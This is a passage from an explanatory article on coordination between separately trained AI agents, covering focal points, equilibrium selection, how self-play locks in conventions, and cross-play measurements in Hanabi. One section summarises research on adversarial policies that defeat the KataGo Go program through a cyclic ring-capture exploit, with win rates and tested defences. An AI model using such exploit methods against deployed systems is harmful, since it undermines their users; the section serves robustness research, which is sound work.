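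All this assumes the partner reasons the same way. The odd lever scores 0 with an agent trained by self-play to pull one of the nine levers worth 1. Treutlein and colleagues note that the best response to a population of self-play agents is to choose at random among those nine, which brings the average score back to 1/9. If a fraction f of partners pull the odd lever and the rest are ordinary self-play agents, the odd lever scores 0.9f on average and any other lever scores (1 − f)/9, so the odd lever is better once f exceeds about 11%.

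### Focal points and equilibrium selection

People often solve coordination problems that contain no odd lever. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City with no prior arrangement. A common answer, according to the American Economic Association, was under the clock at Grand Central Station at noon. Schelling told the Richmond Fed that he designed the exercise to test whether people could coordinate without communicating. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he called such an answer a focal point, a solution that stands out as natural even though nobody has agreed on it.

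Grand Central has no higher payoff than any other meeting place, but it stands out because of what both people know about New York and expect each other to know. The odd lever stands out because of its payoff, which anyone who knows the rules can see. In both cases, the players have a description that fits exactly one option, such as "the lever with a payoff of 0.9", whereas "a lever with a payoff of 1" fits nine.

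Whether 0.9 is the best possible score therefore depends on what the players share besides the rules. If both players could see numbers on the levers, they might both pull the lowest-numbered lever worth 1 and score 1. Hu and colleagues rule this out by assuming, in their version of zero-shot coordination, that the players share no names for the options, so any solution has to come from the structure of the game. This assumption suits agents whose developers have never communicated, but it also excludes the kind of knowledge that Schelling's respondents used.

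The wider question, which game theorists call equilibrium selection, is which equilibrium rational players should expect when a game has several. Harsanyi and Selten, in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), proposed criteria that pick out a single equilibrium as the solution of any noncooperative game. Treutlein and colleagues highlight that this solution does not depend on arbitrary labels. In the robots' left-or-right game, swapping the labels turns "both left" into "both right", so this property rules out those two equilibria and leaves only the coin toss.

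The lever game shows how much this requirement settles. The game has 1,023 equilibria, one for every set of levers over which the two players could randomise. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium that respects all of its symmetries, and here there are three:

| Equilibrium | Score |
|---|---|
| Both always pull the odd lever | 0.9 |
| Both choose at random among the nine that pay 1 | 0.111 |
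| Both randomise over all ten, with slightly more weight on the odd one | 0.099 |

The players still need a rule for choosing among these equilibria, but because they share the same payoffs, both can prefer the one with the highest score. In games where the players rank the equilibria differently, they may not agree even on that rule.

It can be harder than this to tell which options are alike. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2017) show that comparing strategies two at a time, as Crawford and Haller did in 1990, is enough for many two-player matching games but not for games in general. Whether two strategies are interchangeable can depend on whether the players are interchangeable too. Treutlein and colleagues also consider Harsanyi and Selten's solution infeasible to compute for large games. Other-Play, Hu and colleagues' training method, has the more modest aim of finding policies that still score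 well when the partner has relabelled the game.

### A third player, or an inexact equilibrium

Interchangeability depends on having exactly two players. If the lever game had a banker who makes no choices and pays out whatever the other two win, the three payoffs would add up to zero, but players who learned to pull different levers would still win nothing together. Nash remarked in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950) that each player gets the same expected payoff in every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, but that this need not hold in general. Diplomacy, a competitive board game for seven players, rewards forming alliances, so agents can need conventions there too.

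The guarantee also requires an exact equilibrium. Researchers measure how far a policy falls short by its exploitability, which is how much more than the value of the game a best response can win against it. In a large game they can only estimate this, usually by training a new opponent against a frozen copy of the policy. *GARIP* (2026) did this for Connect Four, Othello, Animal Shogi and Hex. How exploitable plain self-play was compared with a modified version depended on whether training in that game cycled through strategies, as it can in rock-paper-scissors. In a game without such cycles, plain self-play produced the least exploitable agent, but the new opponent still won about a quarter of its games against that agent.

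A superhuman Go program can still be far from equilibrium. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by self-play. They trained an "adversary" in games against frozen copies of KataGo, using only the adversary's moves as training data so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. The adversary had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could run KataGo's network on any position, and did so to predict KataGo's replies when searching ahead. It started with random weights and played early, weak versions of KataGo before later ones.

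The researchers' first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. After the researchers barred KataGo from passing early, this adversary lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained another, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and captured all of it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

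This "cyclic" adversary beat KataGo in 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human at that setting. With ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

The adversary is a poor Go player that human amateurs can beat, but it beats KataGo by exploiting a particular blind spot. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without computer help. Two other superhuman programs have the same blind spot. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Matches among such programs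 could easily fail to reveal a weakness they share.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions where the cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it started winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. For the first, they alternated between training KataGo and training its attacker for nine rounds. For the second, they trained a new Go program that used a vision transformer, in case the blind spot came from the convolutional networks that Go programs normally use, which combine information from small patches of the board. The table shows how often adversaries trained against each defended program beat it.

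| Defence | Positions examined per move by the defended program | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions in training, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Cyclic positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Cyclic positions in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these adversaries used some form of the cyclic attack. The defences still made attacks harder. One new adversary won 81% of its games against the program from the nine-round experiment when that program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. The defended programs also learned to beat the particular adversaries they had trained against, but they did not learn the general lesson about rings of stones, which Tseng and colleagues say is easy to teach to novices.

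Since the vision transformer was vulnerable too, Tseng and colleagues suggest self-play as a likely cause. A program that only plays opponents that match its strength and reasoning may have little reason to explore, and may settle on a way of judging whether stones are safe that doesn't work for rings of stones. Blair and Pollack describe something similar, in which two copies of a program stop visiting part of a game. Tseng and colleagues also say the cause may be deep learning more generally.

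Results from Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, give some support to that alternative. Using 24 recorded games by the cyclic adversary, they estimated that its attack would succeed 70% of the time against a convolutional network and 24% of the time against one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. They did not test the mixed network against an adversary trained to beat it. Both networks had learned from a million games between strong human players, so the convolutional one was highly vulnerable to the cyclic attack without ever having trained by self-play.

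## How training settles on one convention and stops adapting

The payoffs in the robots' game favour neither left nor right, yet every training run settles firmly on one side. When one player slightly prefers a side, the other earns more reward by preferring it too, so the learning rule moves both further towards that side.

### A small lean decides the outcome

Call the robots' two options A and B. If the first player chooses A with probability p and the second with probability q, their expected score is

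J = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Many training methods use some form of gradient ascent. They estimate how the score would change if each probability rose slightly, then move each probability a small step in the direction that raises the score. For the first player the rate of change is

∂J/∂p = q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1.

The rate does not depend on the player's own probability, p. Choosing A more often raises the player's expected reward only if the partner chooses A more than half the time. For the second player, the rate is 2p − 1.

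With a step size of 0.1, each update adds 0.1(2q − 1) to p and 0.1(2p − 1) to q, and both are kept between 0 and 1. If both start at 0.51, each value's distance from 0.5 grows by 20% per step, and they reach 1 after 22 steps. If both start at 0.49, they reach 0, also after 22 steps.

| Step | p and q in run 1 | p and q in run 2 | Score within each run | Score of a mixed pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
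| 0 | 0.510 | 0.490 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.562 | 0.438 | 0.508 | 0.492 |
| 15 | 0.654 | 0.346 | 0.547 | 0.453 |
| 20 | 0.883 | 0.117 | 0.794 | 0.206 |
| 22 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Training raises each team's score with its own partner and lowers its score with the other team by the same amount. A mixed pair matched about half the time before training and never matches afterward. Across many runs, the average cross-play score stays at 0.5, but each mixed pair now either always matches or never does.

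The two players don't need to favour the same choice at the start. If p starts at 0.53 and q at 0.48, the gap between them shrinks while their combined preference for A grows. After four steps both favour A, and both go on to reach 1. Only a team that starts exactly balanced, such as one where both players toss a coin, has no direction to move in. Even that team would not stay balanced in practice, because training estimates the gradient from a sample of games, and chance results in the sample push the team towards one choice or the other.

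Chance matters less when the payoffs are unequal, but it still affects the outcome. If the payoff for matching on B is 0.9, the rate of change for p becomes 1.9q − 0.9, which is zero at q ≈ 0.474. A run that starts at 0.49 now ends at A, the better option, but one that starts at 0.46 still ends at B.

Economists studying people have given starting differences a similar role. *Adaptive Dynamics in Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1995) models experiments in which people played coordination games repeatedly. In the model, the likelihood of each outcome depends on how the spread of the players' beliefs interacts with the way they learn.

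### Why populations can leave a convention and a finished agent cannot

Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, asked which conventions survive when many people play the same coordination game for a long time. His players know little about each other. Each looks at a sample of past play, chooses the best reply to it, and occasionally makes a mistake. When mistakes are very rare, the population typically spends almost all its time at one equilibrium.

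Suppose matching on A earns 1 point, matching on B earns 0.5, and each player looks at a sample of ten past choices. A player in a population that plays B switches to A after seeing four A's in the sample, while a player in a population that plays A needs to see seven B's to switch. If each mistake has a 1% chance, four particular mistakes are about a million times as likely to coincide as seven. The population therefore moves from B to A far more easily than from A to B, and over a long enough period it plays A nearly all the time.

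Young's model only partly helps explain self-play. If A and B have equal payoffs, as in the robots' game, leaving either one takes six contrary choices, so the model does not select between them. The model also selects a convention only if players keep making mistakes indefinitely. Self-play usually becomes less random as training goes on, and the policy stops changing when training ends, so a run that has settled on the worse option may never leave it.

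The comparison with several populations carries over better. Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, notes that communities with little contact can end up with different norms by chance even if they are otherwise alike. His example is American regions where doctors treat certain conditions differently although the costs are much the same. Each seed is like a separate community, and cross-play is like the first contact between them. Young (1996), in *The Economics of Convention*, recounts that when Australian states with different railway gauges came into contact, trains between Sydney and Melbourne needed a mechanical switch at the border, a kind of device that two trained policies don't have.

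### How signals get their meaning

Signals acquire meanings through the same kind of feedback. Suppose a speaker sees one of two equally likely meanings and sends signal A or B, and a listener guesses the meaning. Let d be the probability that the speaker sends A for the first meaning minus the probability that she sends it for the second. Let e be the probability that the listener guesses the first meaning after A minus the probability that he guesses it after B. Adding up the cases gives the team's chance of success:

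J = ½ + ½de.

If the listener ignores the signals, e is 0 and the speaker gains nothing by using them consistently. If the speaker sends them at random, d is 0 and the listener gains nothing by paying attention. But if d and e both happen to be slightly positive, each makes it worthwhile to increase the other, until both reach 1. If both are slightly negative, they go to −1, which is the opposite code and works equally well. When a speaker from a run that reached one code is paired with a listener from a run that reached the other, de = −1 and they always fail.

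The number of possible codes grows quickly with the number of meanings. If there are m meanings and m signals, the first meaning can have any of m signals, the second any of the remaining m − 1, and so on, which makes m! codes. If each training run is equally likely to settle on any of them, two runs share a code with probability 1/m!. For any given meaning, the two codes assign the same signal with probability 1/m, so a speaker from one run and a listener from another succeed 1/m of the time on average, the same as if the listener guessed at random.

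For m = 5 there are 120 codes, and a mixed pair succeeds 20% of the time on average. For any one speaker, the 120 possible listeners divide as follows.

| Meanings the listener decodes correctly | Number of codes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44 |
| 1 | 45 |
| 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 5 | 1 |

More than a third of these listeners misunderstand every signal. None of them gets exactly four right, because the remaining signal would then have to match too.

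Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues use a game of this kind in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026). In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and takes one of four actions. Bob sees her action and guesses the number, for 1 point if he is right and −1 if he is wrong. Either player can also bail out of a round for 0. A pair trained together can score 16. If two pairs each choose one of the 24 possible codes at random, a Bob who relies on his own pair's code with the other pair's Alice will be right a quarter of the time and average −8, which is worse than the 0 he would get by bailing out of every round.

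These figures assume that every code is equally likely, which may not hold in real training. A network's design or learning algorithm may favour some codes, which would make separate runs agree more often. If half of all runs chose the same code, for instance, two runs would agree at least a quarter of the time. Cross-play is needed to measure how often runs actually disagree, because the count only shows how much disagreement is possible.

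The count also suggests why nobody can train an agent with every possible partner. Hammond, Craggs and colleagues (2024) note in *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* that symmetries often produce a combinatorial number of conventions even in simple games, and that finding a best response to all of them would be hard even with enough training partners to cover them. Ten meanings and ten signals allow 3,628,800 codes. In Hanabi, a code that gives each of the five colours a different meaning has 120 versions that differ only in which colour means what.

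### How one hint supports the next

The signalling game treats each message separately, but in a longer game players also interpret what their partners did earlier or chose not to do. Several later conventions can then depend on one early convention.

*On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Shih, Sawhney and colleagues, 2021) quotes a Hanabi convention from agents that Jakob Foerster and colleagues trained in 2019. An agent hinted red or yellow to tell its partner that the partner's newest card was playable. The rules don't give those colours this meaning, but a small accident early in training would be enough to start the convention.

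Suppose Bob's newest card is playable 30% of the time. By chance, Alice hints red or yellow in 30% of the cases where it is playable and 20% of the cases where it isn't. After such a hint, the probability that the card is playable is

(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.39.

The hint raises the probability that Bob's card is playable from 30% to 39%, so he has slightly more reason to play it. Once he plays it more often after a hint, Alice scores better if she hints red or yellow mainly when the card is playable. If she comes to give the hint in 90% of the cases where the card is playable and 10% of the others, the probability after a hint rises to 79%.

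Bob now also learns something when Alice does not give the hint. If she could have hinted red or yellow and did something else, the probability that his newest card is playable falls from 30% to under 5%. Bob can stop considering that card and use his turn for something else, and Alice can learn to count on this. She can also use the other colours and the ranks for other messages, perhaps about older cards. All of these habits depend on the original hint convention.

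An outside partner, Carol, might reasonably hint red because Bob holds an older red card that she doesn't want him to discard. Bob plays his newest card instead, and the team probably loses a life. On another turn, Carol gives a different hint because something else is more urgent. Bob expects a red hint when his newest card is playable, so he takes the different hint as evidence that it isn't and may pass over a card he should have played.

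Linked habits are also harder to change. If Bob learned to ignore red hints but still drew conclusions from their absence, he would suit neither Alice nor Carol. Another team's whole system may work as well as Alice and Bob's, but switching to it one habit at a time could keep the score lower until the switch was complete. Gradient ascent makes small changes that improve the score, so it would tend to stay with the original system.

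### What disappears from the training games

As a policy becomes more predictable, it learns from a narrower range of experience. Suppose a training partner takes each of three actions 1% of the time. A situation that requires all three will appear in about one game in a million, but an outside partner might take the same three actions in every game.

Ni and colleagues describe this as a shift in the distribution of trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that make up a game. The jointly trained policies determine which trajectories appear in training. Replacing one of those policies with a new partner produces different trajectories, and the training objective no longer matches the task. Tesauro had the same worry about backgammon opponents with unfamiliar styles.

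In the two-option matching game, two copies with the same p fail to match in 2p(1 − p) of their games. That is half of games at p = 0.5, about 2% at p = 0.99 and none at p = 1. If the players meet twice and remember their first meeting, they can learn how to recover from a mismatch only while mismatches still happen. Once mismatches stop, the score no longer depends on how the players would respond to one. In a neural network, that response may get worse, because training keeps adjusting the same weights to suit other situations.

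Random exploration, in which agents sometimes try an action they don't currently prefer, keeps a few mismatches in the data. But the partner returns to the usual convention on the next move, so the best response is usually to ignore the mismatch. An agent trained this way may learn to carry on after an odd action, which is the wrong response to an outside partner who will act that way every time.

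Wider experience could fill some of these gaps, but the agent also needs a reason to adapt. In Ni and colleagues' game, Bob learns the true number after each round, so he could bail out the first time he sees each action, remember the answer and guess correctly from then on. He would average about 12 points out of 16, whichever of the 24 codes Alice used. But with the Alice he trained with, he could score 16 by assuming her usual code from the start, so self-play would train him to do that instead.

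A cleverer Bob would start with his own Alice's code and change it only when a guess failed. This wouldn't lower his score with her, but self-play wouldn't teach it to him either. His guesses never fail with her, so he gets the same score in training whether or not he has a good plan for failure.

*ConventionPlay* (2026) defines a convention as a set of policies that work together. An adaptive policy can belong to several sets, just as someone who speaks both English and French belongs to two. The Bob who trusts one code belongs to a single set, whereas the cautious Bob can work with all 24 kinds of Alice.

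In an economic model by Goyal and Janssen (1997), two communities had different conventions, and their members could pay to remain able to use both. When interaction was local and the cost of this flexibility was low, the more efficient convention took over both communities. When the cost was high, the risk-dominant convention took over, which is the one a player would choose with no idea what the other would do. At intermediate costs, the two conventions coexisted. Self-play has no second community, so flexibility has no benefit to offset even a small cost.

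A self-play agent with memory may happen to respond sensibly to an unfamiliar partner, but its training does not reward it for doing so. Training with varied partners does not always produce adaptation either. Ni and colleagues found that a single Bob trained with a growing pool of Alices settled into a fixed compromise.

### Finding a convention through repeated play

Two players who are still willing to experiment can often find a convention without shared training. In *Learning How to Cooperate*, Haller and Crawford (1990) worked out optimal strategies for players with identical preferences in a repeated coordination game. The players can see each other's past choices but may have no shared names for the options, as in Hu and colleagues' version of the lever game.

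*Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* (Goyal and Janssen, 1996) sets out the resulting rules for small games. With two options, both players toss coins until they match, as in Boutilier's algorithm. With three, each picks at random in the first round. If they match, they repeat their choices. If they don't, both switch to the option neither chose. Three options are therefore easier than two, because a pair with three is certain to have matched by the second round, while a pair with two has only a 75% chance.

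Hammond and colleagues use a game in which two players choose among ten equal levers twice, seeing each other's first choice before making the second. A mismatch leaves eight levers untouched, so ruling out the two already chosen doesn't help. Without shared labels, the best the players can do after a mismatch is for each to toss a coin between keeping their own lever and switching to their partner's, which produces a match half the time. Their average score over both rounds is 0.65 out of 2.

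Two copies of a self-play agent would score the full 2 points. Agents from separate runs would average 0.2 if each always pulled the lever it settled on in training. If one of them switched to its partner's lever in the second round, the average would rise to 1.1. But an agent never needs to switch levers in self-play, so it doesn't learn to.

Haller and Crawford's players have to search for a convention with each new partner, which lowers their payoffs in early rounds. In some cases, players sometimes choose an inferior option at first, hoping to set a useful precedent. A self-play agent searches during training, with a copy of itself, and has settled on a convention and stopped searching by the time it meets anyone else. This supports the view that self-play agents fail with outside partners because they stop searching too early, not because it is difficult to coordinate without a prior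 agreement.

Goyal and Janssen object that repeated play solves less of the coordination problem than it seems to. Suppose two players with two options have just matched. They could keep matching either by repeating their choices or by both alternating between the two options. Both plans give a perfect score, but if one player repeats and the other alternates, they fail to match in the next round. To use a precedent, players need to agree on what it is a precedent for, which is another coordination problem.

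People may have little trouble coordinating here because repeating a choice feels natural to them. A self-play agent has no such preference unless its design or training supplies it. In the ten-lever game, one run could learn to pull the third lever twice, and another to pull the third and then the seventh. Each agent would score 2 with a copy of itself, but an agent that copied its partner's first lever would fail to match the second agent's next pull.

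Goyal and Janssen make a related point about Bayesian learners, who start with beliefs about their partner's strategy and revise them as they see more. A 1993 result by Kalai and Lehrer implies that such players eventually predict each other correctly if their starting beliefs give some weight to what the other will actually do. Otherwise, they may never learn to do so, however much they observe. Goyal and Janssen describe a player who always thinks the partner is more likely than not to switch to the left option in the next round. If the partner always chooses right, the player keeps choosing left and the two never match.

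A policy trained with only one convention can behave much as if it contained a belief that its partner will follow that convention, even if it has no explicit beliefs. If the agent has a memory, it can record a partner's unexpected action without having learned what to infer from it.

Continued learning helps more in some simple cases. In fictitious play, each player keeps a record of the other's past choices and plays the best response to their frequencies. Sela and Herreiner (1999), in *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, studied games in which players get nothing if they fail to coordinate. Players who remembered the whole history almost surely coordinated, both with each other and with players who remembered only part of it. Two players with limited memories could still fail. The result doesn't carry over directly to Hanabi, where a player would have to infer a partner's whole code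 from a few ambiguous hints rather than from a growing record of choices that both can see.

### Separating the game from the partner

To adapt quickly to a new partner, an agent should change its conventions without relearning the game. Shih and colleagues tried to separate knowledge of conventions from knowledge of the game. In their simplest game, two players each pull one of several arms and score if they pull the same good arm. The rules determine the choice when only one arm is good, but when two are good, the best choice depends on which one the partner pulls.

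Shih and colleagues first tested whether people carry conventions from one task to another. In each of 23 pairs, the partners sat in separate rooms and saw each other's choices only after each try. The pairs had five tries at three problems, one with a single good arm and two with two good arms each, and then moved on to three new problems. On their first try, they did much better on a new problem with the same two good arms as before than on one with two different ones.

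So the pairs kept their conventions but did not extend them as readily to new options. This is a modest human version of Goyal and Janssen's difficulty. A pair that had settled on one arm might have been following "the leftmost good arm" or "this particular arm", and both rules pick the same arm until the good arms change.

Shih and colleagues built an artificial agent whose network has one part for the task, shared across all partners, and a separate part for each partner. Each part assigns a probability to every action, and the agent multiplies the two and rescales the results to add up to 1. During training, a penalty pushes the task part towards the average of the agent's best responses to all its partners. If only one arm is good, every partner pulls it, so the average puts all its weight there. If two arms are good and partners are evenly split between them, the average gives each arm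 one half. With a new partner, the agent keeps the task part and starts a new partner part. The task part already puts its weight on the two good arms, so the agent only has to learn which one this partner prefers.

When the method is used with only one partner, the average best response is just the best response to that partner. It gives an arm all the weight whether everyone must pull it or this partner happens to prefer it, so the agent cannot tell the two cases apart. Training with a few independent partners can reveal the difference. If each of ten partners picks one of two good arms at random, the chance that they all pick the same one is 1 in 512. An agent therefore needs far fewer partners to learn that a choice is arbitrary than to learn every way of making it.

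In tests on the arm-pulling game, a block-placing game and a small version of Hanabi, Shih and colleagues generally found that the version with the penalty adapted best to new partners. It still had to train with each of them, so this was not zero-shot coordination. Shih and colleagues also assumed that a partner's choices in different situations are independent. That is reasonable for separate sets of arms, but in Hanabi the meaning of a red hint affects the meaning of its absence, and a partner who uses one unfamiliar code probably uses others that go with it. Their Hanabi test could hardly examine this because it used only one colour, so a colour hint pointed to every card in the partner's hand and the red-or-yellow convention could not arise.

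## Measuring conventions in Hanabi

To find out how often separately trained agents really disagree, researchers pair them and record the scores in a grid called a cross-play matrix.

### The cross-play matrix

Researchers train several agents with different random seeds, then have each agent play many games with a copy of itself and with every other agent. They record the results in a matrix, where the entry in row i, column j is the average score of agent i playing with agent j. The self-play score is the average of the diagonal entries, and the cross-play score is the average of the rest.

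Four robots from the left-or-right game might give this matrix:

| | Left 1 | Left 2 | Right 1 | Right 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Left 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The diagonal averages 1 and the other twelve entries average one third. Those twelve entries would have the same average if each pairing passed safely a third of the time, so the pattern matters too. The blocks of 1s show two groups of runs, each with its own convention. An agent that does well only with its own copy may have a convention that no other run shares, or it may have too little experience, like the Bobs in the Button Game.

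### Early results

Bard and colleagues published an early matrix of scores for pairs of Hanabi agents. They trained 50 two-player agents in independent runs of a method called ACHA, kept the ten best, and added the best agent from another method, Rainbow. Each pairing played 1,000 games. All the agents averaged about 20 points or more with copies of themselves, but the averages dropped sharply with other agents, and some agents scored close to zero with every other partner. Results were much the same in four-player games, where one agent joined three copies of another.

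Weak play doesn't explain these results, because Bard and colleagues left out the agents that had got stuck below 15 points in training, about a third of the 50. The scoring rule makes the drop look steeper, though, because a team that loses all its lives scores 0. Bard and colleagues note that this rule matters little in self-play but a great deal when partners misread each other.

ACHA agents also played with SmartBot, a hand-written program that assumes its partner follows SmartBot's own rules. SmartBot crashed every time because the ACHA agents made moves that it assumed no partner would make. Simple fixes stopped the crashes, but the teams still scored 0.

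Separate runs can produce similar conventions, as they did for the Rainbow agents, which learned nearly identical strategies in every run. They mostly hinted ranks, usually to mean that the partner's newest card was playable. In two of the runs, the agent played its newest card after 37% to 54% of hints about ranks 1 to 4. Bard and colleagues suggest that the strategies were similar because Rainbow agents remembered only the last action, which left them few strategies to choose from, and because they lost nearly every game early in training, so all the runs may have started learning from about the same estimates. Their more consistent conventions came with lower scores. The best Rainbow agent averaged 20.64 points with its own copy, compared with 22.73 for the best ACHA agent.

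Hu and colleagues made larger matrices a year later with SAD (the Simplified Action Decoder), then the strongest learning method for Hanabi. They trained twelve agents with each version of the method, using four network designs and three seeds for each design, and had every pairing play 10,000 games. The table gives the results for ordinary self-play, which serve as historical baselines. (Other-Play raised the cross-play scores.)

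| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Cross-play score without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |

The SAD agents averaged almost 24 of 25 points with their own partners and about a tenth of that with one another. Agents in the second version also had to predict during training whether each of their cards was playable, safe to discard or neither. Hu and colleagues think this made the agents rely more on what hints literally reveal. The extra task raised the self-play score by only 0.12 points but the cross-play score by 15, so a high self-play score is almost useless for predicting how an agent will do with outside partners.

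The last column shows how much one agent can affect the average. Twelve agents make 132 ordered pairings, and 22 of these include the worst agent. Removing that agent raises the average from 17.65 to 21.09, so those 22 pairings must have averaged only about half a point. Eleven of the twelve agents trained with the prediction task therefore worked together fairly well, and the other failed with nearly all of them. Among the plain SAD agents, removing the worst one barely helped, because nearly all the pairings failed.

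These agents differed in network design as well as in seed, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the seed. For a later test with people, Hu and colleagues took an existing self-play agent that scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in seed. They had picked it for its high cross-play score, so it was probably better than most, but it shows that cross-play results depend on how different the partners are. (Wolski and colleagues tested in 2026 whether changing only the seed is enough.)

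A good cross-play score can also hide a disagreement that rarely comes up. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues trained two separate groups of four agents. Agents from different groups averaged about 20 points together, compared with 23.5 within each group. The groups used colour hints in very different ways, but their agents still played this well together because they seldom gave such hints.

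### One hint with two meanings

A matrix can show that two agents fail together but not how their conventions differ, so both teams of researchers recorded how often each action followed each action by the partner. One ACHA agent, for example, discarded its fourth card after 37% to 45% of colour hints, whichever colour the hint named, though that discard made up only 10% of its actions overall. Another ACHA agent used different colours to tell its partner which card to play.

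Hu and colleagues plotted these responses for the SAD agent with the best cross-play score and for its worst partner, using 1,000 games that each agent played with a copy of itself. The first agent named the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard their first card, but the other agent treated the same hint as an instruction to play its second card.

In this example, these agents are A and B, and the fifth colour is blue. The team has four hint tokens and three lives. B's first card is a red 1, which is useless because the team has already played one. Its second card is the green 5, which cannot be played yet because the green stack has only reached 2. B also holds a blue card, so A can hint blue, and does so to get rid of the red 1.

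The hint uses one token. A's own copy would discard the red 1 and regain the token, so the team would still have four tokens and three lives. B instead plays the green 5, which doesn't fit, so the team loses a life and is left with three tokens. The deck has only one green 5, so the best possible score also falls from 25 to 24. The red 1 is still in B's hand, and A may well hint blue again. If B responds to two more of these hints by playing cards that don't fit, the game ends and the team scores 0.

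A can also misread B's hints. When B hints blue to get A to play its second card, A discards its first card, which the team may have needed.

The plots average over thousands of positions, so they give only a rough picture of what an agent has learned. They also don't separate conventions from ordinary uses of information, since an agent that reads every hint literally will still play a card once a hint has shown that it fits. To measure how much players read into hints, researchers first need to work out what the hints literally reveal.

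### Comparing plays with what the hints reveal

Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, proposed such a measure. Before each play, they calculate the probability that the card will fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards that the player can see. The convention gap is the average of these predictions minus the actual failure rate:

gap = (1/N) Σ pᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ, summed over N plays,

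where pᵢ is the predicted probability that play i fails, and yᵢ is 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds.

In their worked example, hints have shown that a card is red or blue and that its rank is between 2 and 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 can be played successfully. Eight of the cards the player can't see match these hints. One is a red 2 and two are blue 4s, so the play should fail 62.5% of the time. If players made eight plays like this and only one failed, the gap between the expected and actual failure rates would be 62.5 − 12.5 = 50 percentage points.

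Fukushima and colleagues proved that the gap approaches zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player acts only on the record of the game, and the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content. Every deal that fits the record is then equally likely, so the predictions are correct and no way of choosing cards can beat them on average. In about two million simulated plays with partners built to meet these conditions, the gap was −0.01 percentage points.

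If the first two conditions hold, a gap other than zero means that the partner's choices depended on the hidden cards in some further way. The partner may be using an arbitrary code that a stranger could not understand, but a preference for hinting playable cards, which a stranger would understand, also produces a positive gap. In the researchers' simulations, partners with this preference produced gaps of 1 to 15.5 percentage points. The measure therefore does not separate such habits from arbitrary codes.

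The gap also doesn't measure how much information passes between partners. An agent that plays only cards it is sure of always has a gap of zero, whatever its partner signals. Positive and negative gaps can also cancel out. A larger gap doesn't mean better play, because a player can make many risky plays that succeed more often than predicted and still lose too many lives.

### Agents and people on the same scale

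*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) uses the measure to compare people with agents trained by off-belief learning. Level 1 agents learn to read hints literally, and agents at later levels learn to read more into them. The human games came from hanab.live, a public website. Removing unfinished games and likely bots left 425 two-player games with 9,017 plays by 155 people.

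| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Convention gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.57 |
| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.40 |
| Level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.91 |
| Level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.88 |
| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.68 |
| People | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.16 |

The later levels play cards that look riskier than level 1's but lose fewer lives. At level 5, 40% of plays are of a card that has just received a colour hint. A colour hint doesn't reveal the rank, so these plays should fail 41.1% of the time, but only 0.8% do. They account for three quarters of level 5's gap between expected and actual failures.

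People take even more risks by the literal standard. If they had always played the card in their hand that looked safest from the hints alone, 15.6% of their plays would have failed. The cards they chose looked riskier but failed only 5.3% of the time.

The human pairs still scored lower than Level 5, averaging 18.52 points per game to its 24.16. The human players belong to a community that publishes and teaches a system of conventions, so their gap is probably larger than that of casual players. The records don't show whether some of them chatted or drew conclusions from how long a partner took to move, either of which would break the second condition of the proof. A separate collection of 1,858 games from the same website, released with the AH2AC2 benchmark, gave a similar gap of +27.62, but it left out games in which the team lost all its lives.

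### Hints about a different card

People and level 5 respond to colour hints in much the same way. When they played a card right after a colour hint about it, the gap was 40.9 percentage points for people and 40.3 for level 5. They differed most clearly when the hint was about a different card.

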